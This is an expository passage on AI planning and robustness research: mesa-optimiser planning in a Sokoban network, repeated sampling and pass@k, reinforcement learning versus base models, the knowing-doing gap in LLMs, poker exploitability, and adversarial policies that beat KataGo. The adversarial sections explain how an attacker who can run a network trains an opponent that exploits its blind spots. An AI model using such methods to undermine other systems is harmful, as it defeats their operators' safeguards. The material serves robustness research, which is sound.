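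This explains why some plans take several moves to complete. A long path takes time to grow, and a dead end has to disappear before another path can replace it. The network also depends on what it computed earlier. When the researchers erased the stored values in the path channels, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. A loop therefore gives the network more time to develop the plan it has stored.

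The same mechanism could explain the U-turn in the level with two equally good paths. A probe showed that the agent's planned path connected only after three moves, so the agent had to start walking before its plan was complete.

The numbers in the path channels do not seem to include the penalty for each step. The network usually prefers short paths because they connect first. To test this, the researchers placed two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 steps long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares instead, it chose the shorter one. This makes it less likely that the network loops because it has compared the penalty for four steps with the benefit of more planning. If the loops do improve its score on average, training may have produced a useful habit without giving the network a way to calculate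 the habit's value.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal planning. They interpret the path numbers as a learned measure of value that differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. The two-path experiment is evidence for this difference, but the agent usually prefers short paths, so the difference may have little effect on its behaviour.

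The researchers found similar planning structures in four more networks of the same design, but they have not explained everything the original network does, including how it decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make it choose a different plan for no apparent reason. Some loops may come from such quirks, even if others give the network time it needs.

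## Getting better answers from a language model's own samples

The Sokoban network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. A language model can use extra computation more simply, by answering the same question several times. The model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A rival strategy can combine several of these answers or choose between them.

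### Votes and checkers

A majority vote samples several answers and returns the most common one. It needs only more computation. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when at least three of the samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each sample is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy. More samples strengthen both effects, because the vote tends towards whichever answer the model gives most often. With more than two possible answers, voting can help even at 40 per cent. If the other 60 per cent is split evenly among six wrong answers, a vote over many samples will almost always pick the right one.

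Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one a checker rates highest. With a perfect checker, it fails only when every answer is wrong. If each of five independent answers has a 40 per cent chance of being correct, it succeeds 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a majority vote. A program that verifies formal proofs comes close to a perfect checker, but most questions have no such checker.

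A weak checker limits how much extra samples can help. Suppose a model is right in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34 per cent of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers but doesn't change that proportion.

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. For a question with success probability p,

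pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is also the success rate of best of k with a perfect checker, but it describes a strategy only if something selects the right answer. Selecting it with an answer key uses hindsight, as does picking out an agent's best recorded run.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is the chance that k of those samples, picked at random, include at least one correct one. This equals 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct samples out of 10 and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p set to the observed success rate of 0.2, gives 0.67 and underestimates pass@k on average.

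### Why repeated answers share mistakes

Each sample uses independent random draws, but all the samples come from the same weights and the same question. If the model has learned something false, most of its answers may contain the same mistake, so one wrong answer is evidence that the next will also be wrong. The formulas above therefore give misleading results if we use the model's average accuracy for p.

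Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on half of a set of two-answer questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half, for an average of 60 per cent. Taking the majority of five answers raises its accuracy to 99 per cent on the easy half but lowers it to 16 per cent on the hard half. The average falls to about 58 per cent, although the formula predicts 68. A perfect checker reaches about 92 per cent instead of the predicted 99. If the model always solved the same 60 per cent of the questions and always failed the rest, neither method would change its accuracy.

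Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error repeats. They use the decomposition

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

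In a simple version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time, its average score is 0.4, so the squared bias is 0.6² = 0.36. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the total error is 0.6. Averaging the scores of five samples divides the variance by five but doesn't change the bias, which lowers the error to about 0.41. Yet a majority vote on the same question does worse than a single answer, because averaging brings the score closer to 0.4 and a vote turns any score below one half into a wrong answer. A vote therefore removes occasional mistakes on questions where the right answer is the most common one, but repeats a mistake that is the most common answer.

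Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini. They averaged the probabilities the model gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. As expected, variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for a model acting in the world, because nobody can reset the world and try again.

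They also compared o4-mini with o3-mini, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. When they split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were also more incoherent. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, so the longer answers were not more incoherent just because they were wrong more often. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

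A model can become more incoherent while also becoming less erratic. In the simple version above, raising the success rate on a question from 40 to 80 per cent raises error-incoherence from 0.4 to 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Error-incoherence rises because bias falls faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimisation procedure. The larger networks had less of both, but bias fell more.

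They interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance as behaviour that serves no goal. They predict that failures on long tasks will look more like accidents than like a plan. The measurements only partly support this interpretation. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time, its error is all bias, but a false belief would explain that just as well as a wrong goal. Variance can also serve a goal, since a good rock-paper-scissors player randomises on purpose.

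### Comparing base models with their trained versions

Repeated sampling can also help show what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. A base model has learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answers with an answer key, or runs tests on its code, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model when each gets many attempts, the training may have made good answers more frequent without teaching the model to solve new problems.

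Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on maths, programming and visual reasoning, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their maths experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

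In one experiment, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. These are its scores on test problems from the Omni-MATH collection:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
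| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A crossing of this kind can occur with only two problems. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 5 per cent of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 60 per cent and never solves the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 30 per cent and the base model 5 per cent. With 14 or more attempts at each problem, the base model has the higher average because it can solve both.

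Making many attempts also produces lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5 per cent of attempts. Guessing didn't explain most of the base model's successes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, it had one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case.

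On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. But in a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model missed. Trained models also sometimes won at large k. After 150 steps of GRPO, the trained model led by 97.2 to 96.2 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A model trained with another algorithm, Reinforce++, led by 69.7 to 69.1 per cent on Omni-MATH. These leads are small, but they don't fit the claim that base models consistently surpass trained ones.

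Yue and colleagues also subtract a trained model's score on one attempt from the base model's score on 256 attempts. On the Omni-MATH test, the difference was more than 40 points for all six algorithms they tried, and they conclude that training is far from making full use of the base model. But the base model's score assumes that someone with the answer key picks out the correct attempt. Best of n could reach that score in programming if the tests were available, but a student with a new maths problem could not. The 40-point difference therefore includes both possible improvements in the model and the benefit of having the answer key.

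### Replies and later tests

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) questions the metric used by Yue and colleagues. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that training promotes correct reasoning. Another reply is that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide gains on individual ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

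*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) examines whether the crossings are more than noise. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so two curves can appear to cross by chance. Of nine public trained models, only one passed a test for a lead at low k followed by a loss at high k, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing nine models. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6 per cent of its answers, compared with 12.2 per cent for its trained version. The same pair showed no crossing at that limit, an uncertain one at 16,000 tokens and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

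Yang then gave four trained models and their base models 128 attempts at each of 1,060 new competition problems, with the longest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the results did not support a loss for the two with 7 billion. The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model never did. The trained model almost always finished its answers to these problems normally but kept reaching the same wrong result. Most of the problems stayed unsolved even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens from the start of a correct solution.

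Training can have opposite effects on problems that looked equally hard. A base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. Its trained version solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On the second problem, a vote among the trained model's samples would return its most common wrong answer, and a checker would have no correct answer to select.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that such losses may occur when correct answers are rare, because training settles on a wrong approach before a correct one turns up. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and training samples eight answers, the chance that at least one is correct is only about 8 per cent.

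Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives conditions under which training must make some problems harder to solve. Liu models training as moving probability between strategies that many problems share. Suppose 70 per cent of problems can be solved only with algebra and 30 per cent only with geometry, and the language model uses each half of the time. It solves 50 per cent of problems in one attempt and 99.9 per cent within ten. If training raises the use of algebra to 90 per cent, the share solved in one attempt rises to 66 per cent, but the share solved within ten falls to about 90. When each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any such shift makes some of them harder. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can switch to it without making any problem harder. Liu's proofs don't establish which case applies to real language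 models, although Liu claims to have settled the matter.

The effect of training therefore seems to depend on the model and the problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training mostly favours existing solutions when the base model already succeeds, but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Learning from solutions from another source expands the range of problems a model can solve more reliably. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions clearly improved at every k. Yang found that imitation training kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model ahead of its base model for up to 4,096 attempts, while four versions trained with GRPO fell behind after about 200.

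All these comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The makers of the leading commercial systems generally don't release the base models needed for the test, so it remains unclear whether their reasoning models show the same pattern.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If training mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a sampling method might achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which gives each complete answer x a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is its probability under the base model. They set α to 4, so an answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model is 16 times as likely as the other under the power distribution.

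Low-temperature sampling, a familiar shortcut, instead raises the probability of each next token to a power. This produces a different distribution because it doesn't account for how an opening's probability is divided among the answers that follow. Suppose one opening leads to a single complete answer with a probability of 0.4, while another leads to two answers with a probability of 0.3 each. The base model chooses the second opening 60 per cent of the time. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling raises this to 84 per cent, because it gives the second opening a weight of 0.6⁴ and the first a weight of 0.4⁴. The power distribution gives the second opening a weight of only 2 × 0.3⁴, so it chooses that opening 39 per cent of the time.

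Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate the power distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it. They build up an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and revise it ten times after adding each block:

1. Pick a random position in the text so far.
2. Generate the text again from that position to the end of the current block.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, r), where

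r = [p(new)^α × q(old|new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new|old)]

Here q(new|old) is the probability of proposing the new version when starting from the old one. Including it corrects for the method proposing some versions more often than others. The procedure needs no checker or answer key, but for a typical answer it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du report these percentages of correct answers on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA):

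| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained with GRPO on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to the trained model on maths and science and beat it on programming. Sampling at low temperature, which needs no extra computation, gave about three quarters of the gain on MATH500. The largest lead over training, about 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence of how well power sampling works, because training with GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

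*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on harder problems, using newer Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary sampling, while reinforcement learning scored about 13 points higher. On AIME, power sampling did not consistently beat always choosing the most probable next token. It also made the smaller model more likely to repeat itself or reach the length limit before giving a final answer, so a longer limit might have helped.

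Zhang and colleagues then let the trained 4-billion-parameter model choose a token only where the two models' preferred tokens differed, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions. The base model wrote everything else. On 120 AIME problems, this raised the base model's success rate from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" was enough to raise its rate to 13.2 per cent. That word gave the model no facts about the problem, so the base model was already capable of some of the improvement. The other replacements introduced choices the base model would usually not have made, and the method required running both models at every step.

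Sharpening can also make voting less accurate, as research cited by Zhang and colleagues found. In the example with two openings, suppose the two less likely answers are the right solution in different words. Ordinary samples are then right 60 per cent of the time, so a vote among many of them will succeed, but samples from the power distribution are right only 39 per cent of the time, so a vote among those will fail. A likely text does not always give a likely answer, because many different texts can reach the same answer.

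A base model is trained to predict text accurately, and that text includes mistakes. Ordinary sampling reproduces the mistakes at roughly the rate the model predicts them. Someone who wants correct answers has a different goal and can do better by sampling differently. These gains therefore don't show that the model fails at what it learned to do.

### Knowing the right action and taking another

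A single answer sometimes already contains a better strategy. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons and has to learn which gives the highest average reward. In a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), each button's score is its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

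Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to calculate these scores and act on them. Over 64 problems of 50 steps each, 87 per cent of its calculations identified the right button. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). They call this the knowing-doing gap.

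A short program could read the button from the model's calculation and press it, without a simulator, checker or extra samples. The model therefore clearly failed to use a result it had already computed. It is less certain whether the model also lost reward by doing so. With 20 buttons, Gemma2 9B and 27B lost less reward than UCB over 50 steps. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short test, since UCB uses 20 of its 50 presses to try each button once. Even when the model correctly calculates UCB's choice, that choice does not always yield the most reward when few presses remain.

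A vote would probably widen the gap, because the model's most common choice was a button it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues got much better results by having Gemma2 27B try each button once at the start. It then almost matched UCB, so its main weakness was in gathering information. Reinforcement learning also helped, increasing the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button raised that share from about 50 to 70 per cent.

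## Opponents built from the network they defeat

A language model's samples can be used to build a strategy that answers in the model's place, and in a two-player game, a network can be used to build its own opponent. An attacker who can run the network can predict its replies and steer the game towards positions the network handles badly. Opponents of this kind have beaten strong poker and Go programs by wide margins, though the one that beat the Go program loses to amateurs.

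### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a policy is a strategy with the highest expected return against it. If the policy never changes, an agent can learn a best response through ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy's exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than a player would earn if both sides played perfectly.

If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, perfect play by both sides averages 0. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. Throwing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter.

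| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Equal mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these three strategies dominates another when we compare them across opponents instead of across situations. Paper beats rock but does worse than rock against scissors. No opponent can beat the mixture on average, but it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays scissors, while rock wins every round. Exploitability measures a strategy's result only against the opponent that does best against it.

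### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, a program trains against its own latest version. If each new version is a best response to the previous one, a rock-paper-scissors program that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, so the training record looks like steady progress, but exploitability stays at 1.

Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, responds to the average of all past versions instead. Suppose it starts with rock and breaks ties by switching throws. It plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. After these 12 rounds, the average strategy is 4 parts rock, 5 parts paper and 3 parts scissors. The best reply to that mixture wins an average of 1/12 of a point per round, while scissors, the best reply to the latest version, wins every round. The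 program keeps cycling, playing each throw three times in a row, but the average approaches an equal mixture of the three throws.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method behind many strong poker programs, also relies on averages. For each action at a decision point, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. It weights each result in the total by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices allow the game to reach that point. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regret.

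Low regret makes the players' average strategies hard to exploit. Suppose neither player could have earned more than ε extra per round by using one fixed strategy throughout. A fixed strategy earns the same against the average of an opponent's past strategies as it would have earned, on average, against those strategies in turn. Since the two players' actual winnings add up to zero, the best replies to the two average strategies can together earn at most 2ε per round. This argument does not limit how exploitable the latest strategies are, and they may keep changing.

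### Local best response in poker

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and can bet any number of their remaining chips. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. The leading programs of the mid-2010s used a form of CFR to solve a smaller version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game.

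Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a method called local best response. It never sees the program's cards, but it can ask how likely the program would be to take each action with any hand. It works as follows:

1. Start by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, multiply the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with it, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
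3. Work out the expected winnings from each available bet, assuming that the program either folds immediately or both players stop betting. Make the best bet, or fold if every option loses money.

For example, suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely at first, and the program raises with 80 per cent of strong hands and 20 per cent of weak ones. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is 80 per cent. Now suppose the pot holds 10 chips and local best response considers betting 10 more. If the program would fold 40 per cent of the time, and local best response would win 45 per cent of the remaining hands, the bet is worth

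0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips

Lisý and Bowling measured losses in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 per hand, because the players take turns paying one big blind and half a big blind. The programs lost far more in the settings that exploited them best:

| Program | Loss per hand to local best response |
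|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Lisý and Bowling conclude that, even allowing for chance, every program they tested had an exploitability above 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than four times that of a player who always folds. Two of those programs, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three.

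Always folding is still a terrible strategy. It loses 750 per hand to every opponent who stays in the game, while Slumbot lost only about 12 to the competition's winner. Slumbot also beat Act1 head to head, although local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1. A less exploitable strategy therefore does not necessarily do better against a particular field of opponents.

The losses in the table are lower bounds, because a true best response would win at least as much. Local best response can lose even to an exploitable program. One such program did not group hands together. Local best response lost 536 per hand to it when limited to the few bet sizes in the program's smaller game, although an exact best response with the same bets would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 per hand.

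*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the weakness of such programs to how they translate unfamiliar bets into familiar ones. The result with 56 bet sizes shows that translation matters. But Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 to an opponent that used only familiar bets, so most of its losses came from grouping different hands together. These programs played close to perfectly in their smaller games. Their exploitability in the full game reflects their designers' simplifications and is not evidence that they were pursuing something other than chips.

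Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about how a poker hand will continue. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) replaces that rule with an opponent that learns its responses and uses search, so the method can be used in other games, including Go.

### How an opponent learned to beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo is an open-source program that learns by self-play with tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero does.

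Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries specifically to defeat KataGo. Each adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. When searching, it looked for promising moves on its own turns and predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network and sampling from the resulting probabilities. These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search, but they underestimate KataGo's strength when it searches. Training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and longer searches as the adversary improved.

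When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. Human players would usually agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so some critics suggested that KataGo had passed because it was following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off the features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on these computer rules more than on most alternatives. When they prevented KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

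Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, surrounds the ring, and captures it. Using 600 simulations per move, the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which used 4,096. They estimate that KataGo at that setting is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

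If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays both colours equally often, perfect play averages 0. The 97.3 per cent win rate then puts KataGo's exploitability at about 0.95 or more. The maximum is 1, so this measure barely distinguishes one of the strongest Go players in the world from a complete beginner.

The adversary plays badly against ordinary opponents. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it as both Black and White. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was still using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, but this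 one includes a program far above human level.

The adversary had advantages a normal opponent lacks. It could run KataGo's network on any position, KataGo could not adapt, and its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. But these advantages were needed only to discover the strategy. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team, playing without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose from.

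### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with vulnerable rings, and later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new networks when they used search. But after further training against one of them, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 simulations per move.

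Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. New or retrained ring-capturing adversaries had these results:

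| Defended program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo still lost 81 per cent of games to another adversary when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only about 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Extra search protects KataGo more after this training than it did before.

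Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. An adversary trained with 6 per cent of the computation used to train the victim got KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made that move illegal. The adversary could then revive a group that had seemed dead. The adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but won less often when KataGo searched for longer.

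Over the nine rounds, KataGo kept its defences against old attacks but did not generalise from them to new ones. With at least 16 simulations per move, it could usually beat every earlier adversary, partly because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds. In the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one participant had predicted instead that attack and defence might go in circles. KataGo would learn to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another corner, and KataGo would forget the first defence while learning the second.

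Defending against a known attack takes little computation, so training on a much wider range of attacks might eventually work, but finding those attacks is difficult. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation by searching for game settings where an agent fails instead of training an opponent. Tseng and colleagues showed that the defences of the time failed, but the newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so they didn't measure the win rate against KataGo's current networks.

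### A missing skill or a different idea of winning

One explanation is that KataGo's moves are directed at winning, but it misjudges a rare kind of position. Another is that it never represented winning as people understand it and learned only patterns that were correlated with winning in its own games.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network may miscount a group's liberties. It may add each stone's liberties to the totals from neighbouring stones, then pass the result along the group. This works if the group is a line or has branches, but in a ring it can count the same liberties two or three times, making the group look much safer than it is. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so training would do little to replace the simple method with a correct one. He told Scientific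 American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

There is good evidence that the ring causes the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone to break a ring, with almost no other effect on the game, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In one version, the difference was concentrated in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. Training on ring positions changed the same channels.

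Wu suspected that convolutional networks are prone to misjudging rings because they pass information only between neighbours. The vision transformer also misjudges rings, though it doesn't have that restriction, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. In self-play, an opponent that makes the same error is unlikely to exploit it.

KataGo's predictions also suggest that it lacked a skill. In games it lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. If it had predicted a loss and still left the ring undefended, that would have been much stronger evidence that its moves served some other goal.

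Longer searches often correct the mistake too. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. As with AlphaGo Zero, this improvement is evidence that the network's values track winning. But in five harder positions, KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion simulations.

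Another possible interpretation of the predictions is that KataGo, which learned them from games against itself, learned to predict which of two copies of KataGo would win rather than which player should win. If both copies overlook the danger to a ring, the player who owns the ring may win most of those games. A prediction of 99 per cent would then be accurate for self-play but wrong against an opponent who sees the capture.

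To test this, researchers could have KataGo play both sides from positions where the ring is already doomed but its capture is still several moves away. If the ring's owner wins about as often as KataGo predicts, the network has correctly learned the results of its own games. If the owner usually loses, the prediction is wrong even for self-play, which would suggest an ordinary error of judgement.

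The passing attack allows a different test, because KataGo receives the scoring rules as an input. Researchers could give KataGo the same position under rules that count the disputed territory and under rules that don't. If it is equally likely to pass under both, its choice does not depend on who wins under the stated rules. The original games are weak evidence that KataGo lacks the human idea of winning, since most people would have scored the board in its favour.

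Researchers could also take a position where the ring is in danger but KataGo can still save it, and replace the activity of the suspect channels with values from a matching position without a ring. If KataGo then defended the ring, a false signal about it would explain the loss, and the rest of KataGo's judgement would be sound.

So far, the evidence favours a missing skill as the explanation, but the weakness extends beyond one unfamiliar shape. People see only minor differences between the ring attacks and can defend against all of them in much the same way, while KataGo needed separate training for each variation. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. That feature concerns which stones are safe, and a player can misjudge this while still choosing every move in order to win.

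## Measuring whether a model uses the abilities it has

KataGo's losses to ring attacks seem to come from a missing skill, so they are weak evidence about its goal. A language model's low score on a task can also be hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability to do better or may have it and not use it. To tell which, researchers can measure each skill the task requires, estimate how well the model would score if it used them all, and compare that estimate with its actual score on the whole task.

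Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a measure of whether a model uses the abilities it has in April 2025. According to Thomas Kwa's summary in his post *GDM paper*, a model that isn't goal-directed has capabilities but doesn't use them properly.

### Comparing actual and predicted returns

The DeepMind researchers define goal-directedness as

(actual − random) / (predicted − random)

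Here "actual" is the model's average return on the task, and "random" is the average return from choosing at random. "Predicted" is the average return of a simulated rival that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the model on each part of the task but uses its skills fully. If the model earns 16, random choice earns 12 and the rival earns 18, the score is (16 − 12)/(18 − 12), or about 0.67, which means the model gained two thirds of what its skills could have added to the random return.

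The formula doesn't use the best possible return. A perfect player might earn 25 on this task, but a model that earned 18 would still score 1 if that was the most its skills allowed. A more skilled model can get a lower score for the same return. If the return predicted from its skills were 20 and it earned 16, it would score 0.5.

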